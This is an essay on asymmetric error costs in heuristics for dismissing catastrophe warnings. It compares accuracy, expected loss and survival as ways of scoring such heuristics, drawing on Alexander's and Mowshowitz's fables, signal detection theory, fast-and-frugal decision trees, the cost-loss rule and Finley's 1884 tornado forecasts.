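# Asymmetric error costs in heuristics for dismissing catastrophe warnings

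## What it means to dismiss catastrophe warnings as a class

A catastrophe warning is a claim that a specific large harm, up to human extinction, will or may well happen unless someone acts. People have issued such warnings about volcanoes, epidemics, famine, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and many of the disasters never came. One response is blanket dismissal, the policy of neither investigating nor acting on any catastrophe warning, whatever its content. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves the work of judging each case. If true warnings are rare, a person who follows it will nearly always be right. But the two possible errors differ greatly in severity. Heeding a warning means taking protective action that uses substantial resources, which are wasted if the warning was false. Dismissing a true warning may mean losing everything. People disagree about how to judge a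 rule that is rarely wrong but may be disastrous when it is.

Dismissing catastrophe warnings as a class means following a policy of rejecting them all, whatever the evidence for each. An engineer who inspects a dam and concludes that it will hold has judged one warning on the evidence, and a different set of cracks would have led her to a different conclusion. Someone following the blanket policy would dismiss the warning whatever the cracks looked like. Both may use the same words, so even a long run of correct dismissals does not show which method a person is using. Judging the policy requires looking at all the warnings it covers, including those not yet issued.

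Few people argue in print that catastrophe warnings should be dismissed as a class. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes close in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He dismisses talk of extinction by AI as nonsense and places it at the end of a list of earlier panics (famine in the 1960s, overpopulation in the 1970s, peak oil), all of which he counts as wrong. Even Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern in a similar list, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves evaluation apart from the trend. A history of failed warnings supplies a base rate, the share of warnings in a class that are true. This is a sensible place to start, but people who dismiss the whole class stop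 there, without evaluating the reasoning behind each warning.

### Four outcomes, and two meanings of "hit rate"

Suppose 1,000 warnings arrive and exactly one is true. Each warning is either true or false, and is either heeded or dismissed, so there are four possible outcomes. The table compares a judge who dismisses every warning with a hypothetical selective judge who heeds twenty, including the true one.

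| Outcome | Warning | Response | Blanket dismissal | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | true | heed | 0 | 1 |
| Miss | true | dismiss | 1 | 0 |
| False alarm | false | heed | 0 | 19 |
| Correct dismissal | false | dismiss | 999 | 980 |

Blanket dismissal is right about 999 of 1,000 warnings, or 99.9%, but misses the only one that called for action. The selective judge catches that warning and scores 98.1%. The dismisser's score is one minus the base rate, and he would get it without reading any of the warnings. It is also very hard to beat. The judge and the dismisser agree on every warning she dismisses, so their scores can differ only on the ones she heeds, and she comes out ahead only if more than half of those are true. With one true warning in a thousand, she would have to heed that one and no others, since a single false alarm would reduce her lead to a tie.

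*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) describes three months of tornado forecasts made in 1884 by John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, for the area east of the Rocky Mountains. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 were right, over 96%. A correspondent who signed himself "G." wrote to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and average a good ninety-five per cent. On Finley's figures, that approach would have been right 98.2% of the time, because it would have avoided his 72 false alarms and lost only his 28 correct tornado forecasts. But it would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred in those months, including the 28 that Finley predicted.

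The phrase "hit rate" hides this difference. In everyday speech it usually means the share of verdicts that turn out right, but forecasters often use it to mean the fraction of actual events that were correctly forecast. The Developmental Testbed Center's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test* gives "Hit Rate" as another name for this fraction, the probability of detection. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research body, also uses the phrase in that sense and puts Finley's figure at slightly more than half. Ebert and Milne use it both ways within a few pages. Blanket dismissal in the table has a hit rate of 99.9% in the everyday sense and zero in the forecasters' sense, so a defender and a critic of the policy could each truthfully quote a "hit rate" that contradicts the other's.

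Two plainer terms avoid this problem. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts, positive and negative, that are correct. *Detection rate* is the share of true warnings that the judge heeds.

Two more terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. The primer in *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on lapses of attention, places the evidence on a single scale, with one spread of values for cases where the signal is present and another for cases where it is absent. The *criterion* is the point on that scale at which the judge switches from "absent" to "present", or, with warnings, from dismissing to heeding. *Discriminability* (d′) is how well the evidence separates true warnings from false ones, wherever the judge sets the criterion. In these terms, blanket dismissal is a criterion set so high that no evidence can reach it, so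 the quality of the evidence makes no difference to how well the dismisser performs.

### Alexander's guard and volcano

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the problem with fables in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). In one, a security guard at a pillow shop stops checking noises because they always turn out to be the wind. Burglars come only once every decade or two, so his rule is right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock bearing the words "there are no robbers". In another, a doctor tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing serious and to take two aspirin. Most of them remember her as reassuring, but over her career two or three die of something she would have found if she had looked.

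In the fable closest to catastrophe warnings, a queen rules an island with a volcano. The volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, regardless of what happened the year before, and the signs of an eruption are faint, such as a change in the lava's colour or the smell of sulphur. The queen founds a society of vulcanologists. Some members honestly try to read the signs, while others secretly consult a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" on it. When an honest member raises an alarm and nothing happens, the queen punishes him. She grumbles at members who say the question is hard and promotes those who confidently told her all was well. Her successors do the same. After five hundred years, only the rock's followers remain, and they are still consulting it when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

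Rulers need not be stupid to trust advisers who dismiss every warning. When the danger is rare, false alarms are far more common than misses, so advisers who never raise an alarm look the most accurate over any period a ruler is likely to review. Alexander adds that advisers have their own motive to dismiss warnings, because it is more humiliating to fail by ignoring a rule that even a rock could follow than by overlooking something subtle that everyone else overlooked too.

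He also argues that experts who rely on the rule of thumb can make their listeners overconfident. Suppose the rule alone makes someone 99.9% sure that a disaster will not happen. She then consults several experts, who all claim to have additional evidence that it will not, and her confidence rises to 99.999%. This cuts the odds of disaster about a hundredfold, which would be justified if the experts were a hundred times more likely to reassure her when no disaster is coming than when one is. But if they are secretly using the same rule, they will reassure her in both cases, and her confidence should have stayed at 99.9%.

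The fables are invented, but experiments have found something like the guard's drift. Psychologists ask people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, and vary how often a target is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence before reporting one, with their criterion shifting towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from clutter showed no reliable change.

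The shift was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed a correct "absent". Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts than larger ones, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. Searching a suitcase also differs from judging a forecast of famine. Still, the finding makes it plausible that conscientious people can gradually become more dismissive after repeatedly being told that there was nothing there, even if no one punishes them.

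### Mowshowitz's reply

In *Rock is Strong* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the fables one at a time and doubts the 99.9% figure. A columnist who debunks strange claims and has got one wrong would need a thousand columns to be that accurate. The accuracy of a rule of dismissal depends on which claims it covers. "Your ridiculous-sounding idea is wrong" fails much more often than "Your perpetual motion machine does not work", which never fails, because plenty of true things sound ridiculous. Mowshowitz does not think the broader rule would be right even 98% of the time on claims about Covid treatments. The one in a thousand in the table is likewise an assumption, and the real figure for catastrophe warnings will depend on which warnings are counted.

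He also thinks the heuristic can help a guard who still uses his own judgment. A novice who takes every gust for a burglar would do well to remember that most noises are the wind, provided he still gets up when he hears something smash. This again treats the base rate as a starting point, which supports using the heuristic but not dismissing every warning.

For the island's fate Mowshowitz blames the queen. She asked for warnings of eruptions and rewarded reassurance, so reassurance is what she got. His remedies are practical:

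- Let other people judge whether an alarm was justified on the evidence, and reward it if it was, even when no eruption follows.
- Work out how often alarms ought to sound, and grow suspicious if too many years pass without one.
- Keep three departments that do not talk to each other, and punish the one that stays silent when the other two warn.
- Now and then, secretly dump something foul-smelling by the volcano and see who reports it.

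The last of these avoids the main difficulty with rare disasters, which is that a ruler may wait centuries for a real one that would test her advisers.

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree most about whether the dismisser does any harm. Alexander also describes a weatherman in a port who never forecasts a hurricane and keeps his post even after one sinks the ships. Mowshowitz applauds the weatherman, because cancelled voyages are expensive and the town grew rich while he kept the ships sailing. In Mowshowitz's view, the town is right to ignore the other forecasters if a hurricane follows only 2% of their alarms, but at 20% the weatherman might deserve to be fired. If those forecasters do no better than a shaman throwing bones, their alarms are worthless however terrible hurricanes may be. Mowshowitz defends the doctor in a similar way. At two patients an hour for forty years, she sees about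 160,000 people. If she misses three cancers, one of them untreatable, there are two preventable deaths, or one per 80,000 visits. Mowshowitz weighs these against the needless tests and treatments she spared her other patients.

He holds listeners responsible for avoiding false confidence. Anyone who knows that a rule is 99.9% accurate should expect the experts to agree with it, so the experts' agreement should hardly make them more confident. That seems right for listeners who know what the experts are doing, but it helps the queen less, because her advisers hid the rock from her.

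Mowshowitz's case for ignoring warnings, made in defence of the weatherman, depends on the harm being one that a town can absorb. He says the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for something that kills everyone, such as an engineered plague or an unsafe artificial general intelligence.

### Accuracy, expected loss and survival

Much of this disagreement comes from scoring the same conduct in different ways, and there are three main candidates for the score.

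Accuracy is the simplest measure, and blanket dismissal does extremely well on it. But the figure depends on how many separate verdicts are counted. A former lifeguard, commenting on *Rock is Strong*, estimated that someone was drowning in about 1 of every 100,000 glances at the pool, and reckoned that a guard who was right "only" 99.999% of the time would have had at least one dead child. If the guard had glanced twice as often but made no more mistakes, his accuracy would have been higher and the same child would still have drowned.

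Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window and decides whether to cycle or drive. Each of the four combinations of choice and weather has its own benefit or loss, and a sensible commuter weighs these along with the look of the sky. By this measure, a policy can be wrong more often and still be better. In the table, the selective judge makes nineteen false alarms and the blanket dismisser makes one miss, so the selective judge has the lower expected loss if a miss does more than nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The best criterion for heeding a warning can be calculated exactly, and it depends on the base rate as well as the losses. Weather services already think this way. CAWCR says that a forecast of clear skies over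 the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, and accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict fog at airports too often because a missed fog is so costly.

The remaining way to judge a rule is by whether the people who follow it survive. The loss that matters here is ruin, which nobody recovers from and which ends all further decisions. An expected-loss calculation counts a ruinous miss as one very large loss, which enough savings elsewhere can outweigh. People who put survival first reply that savings are no use to the dead, and that a small yearly chance of ruin adds up for anyone who keeps taking it. Survival adds nothing as a measure for the pillow shop, since the owner can absorb a burglary and hire a better guard. It matters on the island, where the advisers were right for five hundred years but their one error was ruinous.

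## The case for judging dismissal by how often it is right

Anyone can check a rule's accuracy by counting the listener's correct verdicts, which takes no theory of value and no guess about the future. Calculating expected loss requires a probability and a size for each disaster, and for many catastrophe warnings those numbers come from the people issuing the warning. Judging by survival has a similar weakness, because anybody can describe a danger that nobody would survive. Someone who judges rules by accuracy would therefore say that the blanket dismisser has been right 999 times, while his critics rely on a very large estimate of the harm from a hypothetical disaster.

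Hardly anyone defends blanket dismissal outright, so the case for it has to draw on work done for other purposes. Most of the material comes from ecological rationality, a research programme in psychology, and from an essay in which Alexander uses fables to argue against dismissal.

### Judging a rule by where it is used

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues started the programme in the 1990s. They argued that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment where it is used, and opposed the idea that a rational person must obey the axioms of logic and probability and maximise expected utility. They test a heuristic by how well it predicts new cases, how little information it needs (its frugality) and how little time and effort it takes.

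Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, explains why people cannot always calculate the best choice. Calculating expected utility requires what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the decision-maker knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of each act. The probabilities in a small world may be known, as in roulette, or unknown, as with a slot machine whose bias is undisclosed, where a player can still use subjective estimates. Under what Gigerenzer calls uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so there is no definite set to which people could assign even subjective probabilities. He argues that most important decisions, including the planning of wars, involve uncertainty.

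A warning about a new technology or an unfamiliar disease often looks like that too. If so, multiplying losses by probabilities produces a number with little evidence to support it, and a listener might do better to ask which simple rule has worked. Blanket dismissal does well on all three of the programme's tests. It is nearly always right if true warnings are as rare as its defenders think, it uses no information about the individual warning, and it takes no time.

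These rules save less effort than they seem to. The best-known rule in the programme, take-the-best, decides which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports the criticism that someone must first find out which clues are reliable, and that the usual estimates of effort omit this work. The same criticism applies to dismissing warnings. The dismissal rule takes no effort to follow, but a person can know that it is 99.9% accurate only if somebody has examined a great many warnings.

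### Why a listener might refuse to listen

Warnings are easier to write than to check. A person can write one in an afternoon, and there is no limit to how many people can write, while checking a single claim may take an expert weeks. Even at one working day each, the 1,000 warnings in the earlier table would take an expert more than four years to check, and only one of them was true.

Checking every warning might be worth it if checking reliably picked out the true one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) doubts that it would for most people. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and then of the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they contradicted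 one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments had to be false, though all had seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

He gives a Bayesian justification. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way. Reassurance from the rock's followers was worthless for the same reason. Even a fairly good judge may have to doubt the warnings that convince her. If one warning in 1,000 is true, and true warnings are ten times as likely to convince her as false ones, a warning that convinces her still has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being true.

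Alexander thinks that politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue the average uneducated person into anything, so refusing to believe whatever sounds "weird" is a sensible defence. He calls taking ideas seriously the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. Very clever people hold back too. He has never heard a coherent refutation of the doomsday argument, which uses probability to suggest that humanity will end fairly soon, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

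Even a listener who reasons perfectly may gain nothing from someone with an interest in persuading her. In the main example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant whom she thinks 30% likely to be guilty. She gets one point for a just verdict and none for an unjust one, so her score is in effect her accuracy. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. His best choice is a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 60, of whom 30 are guilty. These even odds are just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

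The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts (30 convictions and 40 acquittals). She would also have reached 70 by acquitting everyone without listening to the prosecutor, so if listening takes any time or effort, she should not listen. A campaigner who decides which evidence about a danger to collect, and which questions to leave alone, is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

Still, neither argument supports dismissing everything. The judge gains nothing because the prosecutor controls all the evidence, and she would do better with her own investigator. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Good's principle, under which someone deciding alone cannot expect to do worse by receiving free information. The known exceptions involve other players who know different things, or probabilities too imprecise to state as single numbers. Dismissers can appeal to those exceptions, or object that information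 is seldom free, but whether either response applies depends on who is giving the warning and how much time or money it would take to check.

Alexander also limits his rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his reason in most other cases. More importantly, he defers to experts, which is different from dismissing warnings. If the archaeologists themselves announced that a dam was about to flood their site, he would believe them under his rule. He adds that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and make it known.

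### Simple rules when data are scarce

True catastrophe warnings are rare, and simple rules have an advantage when there is little data to learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this advantage by splitting the average squared error of an estimate into the square of its *bias*, which is how far off the estimates are on average, and its *variance*, which is how much they change from one set of data to another. A flexible method has little bias, but with few data it fits chance patterns in the sample. A rigid rule makes the same mistake every time, but if that mistake is small, its estimates can still be more accurate than the flexible method's.

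Let *p* be the true share of warnings that come true. Someone who dismisses every warning treats *p* as zero, whatever the data, so his squared error is always *p*². A careful listener estimates *p* as the share of the last *n* warnings that came true. Her estimate is right on average, but it depends on which warnings she happened to see, and its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. His error is smaller than her expected error when *n* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, she needs 999 past warnings for her expected error to be as low as his.

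This is about the strongest statistical case for dismissal, but it assumes that an estimate that is too low is no worse than one that is too high by the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people sometimes care about the direction of their errors, and gives the example of William Tell, who had to shoot an apple off his son's head. The direction matters here too, because only an estimate of zero implies that no disaster, however large, would justify any precaution. Someone who rounds 1 in 1,000 down to zero makes a tiny numerical error but commits himself never to act.

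The success of simple rules also does not favour dismissal in particular, because simple rules can raise alarms too. In one of Gigerenzer's own examples, economists at the Bank of England and researchers from his group built simple decision trees to predict which banks would fail. They had found that simple heuristics beat complex models for calculating banks' capital requirements when data were limited and extreme losses were relatively common.

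Gigerenzer also warns against relying on past frequencies when the world may change suddenly. He borrows the "turkey illusion" from Nassim Taleb, in which a turkey fed every day grows more confident of being fed until the day it is slaughtered. The dismisser's confidence comes from a long run of false warnings, so it too depends on assuming that things will go on as before.

### What the programme does about unequal errors

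Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose judging rules by their accuracy mainly as an alternative to judging them by their logical consistency. They say that a rule that predicts well can be rational even if it violates the axioms of consistency. Their argument does not show that a rule that is right more often is better than one that avoids the worst mistakes, and Gigerenzer himself has helped to study what happens when one mistake is much worse than the other.

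*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, by Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, examines fast-and-frugal trees, which are checklists of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order. At each question before the last, one answer settles the decision and the other leads to the next question. At the last question, both answers settle it. A tree with five questions therefore has six exits, while a tree covering every combination of answers would need 32.

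New York paramedics used a tree of this kind, called START, on 11 September 2001. If an injured person can walk, treatment can wait. If they cannot walk, the paramedic checks whether they are breathing and immediately treats anyone who is not. Those who are breathing also get immediate treatment if they are taking 30 or more breaths a minute, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands. Otherwise, they can wait.

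Luan and colleagues found that the exits play the part of the criterion in such a tree. In their example, emergency doctors decide whether to send patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit or a regular bed. The doctors ask whether the electrocardiogram shows a certain change, then whether chest pain is the main complaint, then whether any of five other danger signs is present. Luan and colleagues compared four trees that have these questions in the same order and differ only in where the first two exits lead. In the table, a lower criterion means the tree sends patients to coronary care more readily.

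| First exit | Second exit | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | Coronary care | −1.47 |
| Coronary care | Regular bed | −0.88 |
| Regular bed | Coronary care | −0.31 |
| Regular bed | Regular bed | 0.37 |

The doctors' own tree is in the second row. In data from 89 patients, it caught everyone who needed coronary care. The tree in the first row did too, but the published figures imply that it also sent nearly nine in ten of the low-risk patients to coronary care, compared with about half for the doctors' tree.

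Whenever two trees use the same questions in the same order, the first exit where they differ determines which one raises the alarm more often, unless they tie. For example, a tree that can raise the alarm at its first question but can only dismiss at the next three raises it at least as often as a tree with the opposite pattern. In simulations of 6,006 sets of clues, rearranging the exits shifted the criterion a great deal but had little effect on how well the trees distinguished the two kinds of case.

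Luan and colleagues then penalized the two errors differently. Every correct decision earned 10 points. When a false alarm lost 10 points and a miss lost 50, the tree with an alarm at every early exit earned the most, and the doctors' pattern came close behind. When they swapped the penalties, the all-alarm tree fell far behind the others. A person can pick a suitable tree knowing only roughly which error is worse. A rival method that took a majority vote among the clues, and so could not adjust its criterion, did poorly when misses carried the larger penalty.

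The trees also kept the advantages of simplicity, with higher payoffs than the ideal statistical model until that model had about 200 cases to learn from. When misses were heavily penalized and checking each clue reduced the payoff, a more elaborate model designed to limit checking needed roughly 1,500 cases to match the trees.

Ecological rationality favours simple rules under uncertainty, but it does not require judging them by accuracy alone, because people can adjust the rules to the mistake they most need to avoid. Blanket dismissal cannot be adjusted this way because it checks no signs, whereas even the decision tree least inclined to raise an alarm will raise one if every sign is bad.

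A defender can fairly object that these payoff comparisons assume half of all warnings are true. If only one in 1,000 is true and the penalties stay the same, heeding a warning is the better choice only when the evidence is at least about 333 times as likely under a true warning as under a false one. A listener who seldom meets evidence that strong would dismiss almost everything. But her decision would still come from weighing the two errors, and a larger penalty for misses would change it.

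The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a balance of errors that suits credit-card fraud detection may not suit cancer screening, even if fraud and cancer are equally rare, so whether a method is good depends on what it is for. Accuracy is the right score for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge because her two errors are equally bad for her. Anyone who scores responses to catastrophe warnings by accuracy has to argue that the two errors are equally bad there too, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

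### Whether the dismisser deserves the credit

Even if blanket dismissal suits the world as it is, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) would question whether following it makes a person rational. In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, they accuse ecological rationalists of a "locus shift", which means showing that a habit of mind is well adapted and then giving the individual thinker credit for it. Immune systems are sophisticated too, but people don't get credit for having them. Seeing causes everywhere may have helped our ancestors, if missing a real cause did more harm than imagining a false one, but a man who thinks black cats bring bad luck is still irrational. To count as rational, he would need some understanding of what he is trying to achieve and why his method should work.

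A habit can also outlast the conditions that made it useful. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a roulette number is due because it has not come up lately. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended it on the grounds that it is rarely a fallacy in a world without casinos, since after five days of rain, sunshine may be due. Boudry and colleagues reply that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos, and that an experienced gambler has all the evidence he needs to see this. Ignoring alarms might likewise have served people well when the worst possible outcome was a lost harvest, but badly once larger disasters became possible.

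On this view, a dismisser deserves no credit for a good record alone. Someone who dismisses warnings because his friends do, or because alarm embarrasses him, is right 99.9% of the time, as often as someone who has thought the matter through.

Boudry and colleagues supply part of a decent answer for the defender. Some people guess that the city they have heard of is larger than the one they have not, can explain why this tends to work, and stop doing it when they have good reason to think it will mislead them. Boudry and colleagues say it would be uncharitable to deny that such people are rational. Gigerenzer says that his programme includes heuristics that people use deliberately, as doctors do in diagnosis. Baseball players catch fly balls by keeping the angle of their gaze constant, mostly without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the pilots who landed an airliner on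 the Hudson River used the same rule on purpose, to work out that they could not reach a runway. A dismisser could also use his heuristic deliberately, on the grounds that very few warnings are true, that he cannot tell which, and that finding out would not be worth the effort.

That covers the first half of what Boudry and colleagues ask for. The second half is harder for him: he must also be willing to drop the rule when there are signs that it is failing. He would have to look into at least some warnings to notice such signs, and then he would no longer be dismissing them all.

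Their example of seatbelts raises a different problem for judging by accuracy. Drivers expect to arrive safely, and nearly always do, but they fasten their seatbelts because the belt is a small nuisance compared with going through the windscreen. An observer who took the belt for a prediction of a crash would mark them wrong on almost every trip. Heeding a warning is also an action, so a person can agree with the dismisser that a warning is probably false and still have good reason to act on it. Whether she does depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it might prevent, and her record of correct predictions measures neither.

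## The case for judging dismissal by expected loss

Someone who judges policies for handling warnings by expected loss adds the spending on precautions under each policy to the losses from disasters, and prefers the policy with the lower total over the long run. A wrong verdict counts only for the spending or losses it causes. Weather forecasters and psychologists have worked out most of the mathematics, starting from a simple rule.

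### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule for people who use weather forecasts. Suppose a road manager can protect against ice by paying a cost *C* for grit. If she doesn't pay and ice forms, she suffers a loss *L*. Ice forms on a fraction *p* of nights. If she grits every night, she pays *C* every night. If she never grits, she loses *L* on the icy nights and nothing on the others, an average of *pL*. Knowing only how common ice is, she should grit if

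*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the threshold for protecting is a 10% probability. If a forecaster gives a probability for tonight, the decision-maker compares that probability, rather than the long-run frequency, with the threshold.

*L* covers only the loss that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a flood would do 100 units of damage, and moving the furniture upstairs costs 1 unit and prevents half the damage. The avoidable loss is 50, so the move is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the move prevented all the damage, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 1%. A precaution that prevents no damage is never worth buying, however bad the disaster. Someone who predicts a catastrophe and says nothing can be done about it has therefore given listeners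 no reason to spend money on precautions, though they may want to check whether something can be done.

The few studies that put figures on *C*/*L* found low thresholds. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower with a threshold of 3% should protect the crop when the chance of bad weather is 4%, even though the weather will probably be fine.

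Someone who wants to be right as often as possible would use a threshold of 50%, since above that "it will happen" is the better guess. In the cost-loss rule, a 50% threshold treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. A false alarm wastes *C*, while a miss loses *L* but saves *C*, a net loss of *L* − *C*, so the two errors are equally bad only when *L* = 2*C*. Choosing a policy by counting correct verdicts therefore treats every disaster as though it did twice as much avoidable damage as the precaution costs, even if the counting itself requires no theory of value.

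Not every loss has a price, so Richardson also gives a version of the rule that uses utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. The manager assigns 1 to the best outcome (no ice and no spending) and 0 to the worst (ice on an untreated road). Her threshold is the probability of ice at which she is indifferent between paying for grit and taking the risk. If she dreads a large loss, as Richardson thinks most people probably do, her threshold will be lower than *C*/*L*. The original calculation also assumes that she will be around for many more winters, so that savings can make up for losses. That assumption fails if a loss ruins her.

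### Weighing the evidence for a particular warning

Most warnings come with some evidence, which may be strong or weak. Signal detection theory extends the rule to take account of it. Suppose a fraction *p* of warnings are true. Before a judge looks at the evidence, the odds that a warning is true are *p* to 1 − *p*. She then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the warning were true than if it were false. She should heed the warning if the resulting odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed:

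β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Each cost is how much worse the error is than the correct decision. Luan and colleagues give a more general form of the formula, and the 333 in their payoff scheme follows from it. With one true warning in 1,000, the first bracket is 999, and their heavier penalty made a miss three times as costly as a false alarm, so the threshold is 999 divided by 3. If there is no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the cost-loss rule.

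Discriminability (d′) does not appear in the formula. Better evidence does not change how convincing a warning has to be, but it makes true warnings more likely to reach that level and false ones less likely.

Suppose that one warning in 1,000 is true, a false alarm costs 1 and d′ is 1. If the evidence for true and false warnings follows bell curves, a d′ of 1 means the average true warning is one standard deviation more convincing than the average false one. This evidence is modest, since a judge comparing one true warning with one false one would find the true one more convincing about 76% of the time. The table shows how the best rule changes with the cost of a miss, with losses averaged per warning.

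| Cost of a miss | β | Accuracy of the best rule | Loss under the best rule | Loss if she dismisses everything | Loss if she heeds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 69% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

When the loss from a miss is 10, dismissing every warning is practically as good as the best rule, which would heed only about one true warning in 50,000.

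When a miss costs 1,000, the best rule heeds 69% of true warnings and 31% of false ones. Over 1,000 warnings, a judge using this rule can expect about 309 false alarms, at a cost of 1 each, and a 31% chance of missing the one true warning, which adds an expected cost of 308. Her expected total is 617, compared with the dismisser's 1,000, although her accuracy is about 31 percentage points lower. Using the evidence saves her about 0.38 per warning compared with either dismissing or heeding everything, so she should not examine the warnings if doing so costs more than that for each one.

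When a miss carries a loss of 10,000, the best rule is to heed nearly every warning, including 96% of false ones. This rule is wrong more than 96% of the time, yet its loss is only a tenth of the loss from dismissal. But it is hardly better than heeding every warning without reading it, so investigation is worth very little here too.

Investigation is therefore most useful when the base rate and the two costs leave the decision close. The base rate matters as much as the cost of a miss. If only one warning in a million were true, a miss costing 10,000 would bring β back to about 100, and near-total dismissal would again be the best rule. A dismisser can therefore defend his policy by expected loss if he shows that true warnings are rare enough to offset the harm of missing them, but a record of being right 999 times out of 1,000 is not enough to show this.

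### What Finley's forecasts were worth

Sergeant Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts provide real figures to test this on. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the ten-year argument they started about how to score forecasts. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert accused him of the "serious fallacy" of treating forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult. Gilbert also pointed out that Finley would have scored higher by never forecasting a tornado.

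Other critics proposed their own scores. Gilbert left out the correct forecasts of no tornado, which reduced Finley's success to 23%, and then removed the hits Finley could expect by chance, which left 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce arrived at 52%. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated 14% by one method and 36% by another, but thought little of the second. He called Finley's original percentage a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". The German meteorologist Köppen doubted that any single number could express the worth of a prediction, and compared the attempt to putting a figure on the value of a person or a nation.

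The cost-loss rule supports Köppen's doubt, because the same forecasts can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times, and was wrong 23 times. Suppose people pay *C* after every warning, which averts a loss of *L* if a tornado comes. By CAWCR's method, the total cost is the number of warnings times *C* plus the number of misses times *L*. Following Finley therefore costs 100*C* + 23*L*. Never warning costs 51*L*, since every tornado is then a miss, and always warning costs 2,803*C*. The table gives the totals in units of *C*.

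| *L*/*C* | Never warn | Finley's forecasts | Permanent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 146 | 2,803 |
| 10 | 510 | 330 | 2,803 |
| 55 | 2,805 | 1,365 | 2,803 |
| 200 | 10,200 | 4,700 | 2,803 |

Never warning has the lowest expected loss if *L* is less than about 3.6 times *C*. Finley's forecasts have the lowest expected loss if *L* is between about 3.6 and about 118 times *C*, and a permanent alarm does if *L* is higher than that.

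Both boundaries follow from the cost-loss rule. After one of Finley's warnings, the chance of a tornado was 28%, so heeding him was worthwhile when *C*/*L* was below 0.28, or *L*/*C* was above 3.6. When he forecast no tornado, the chance was about 0.85%, so someone whose potential loss was more than about 118 times the cost of protection should have taken cover whatever he forecast. Köppen examined forecasts by comparing the weather that followed each kind of prediction, and a user of Finley's forecasts needs only these two percentages.

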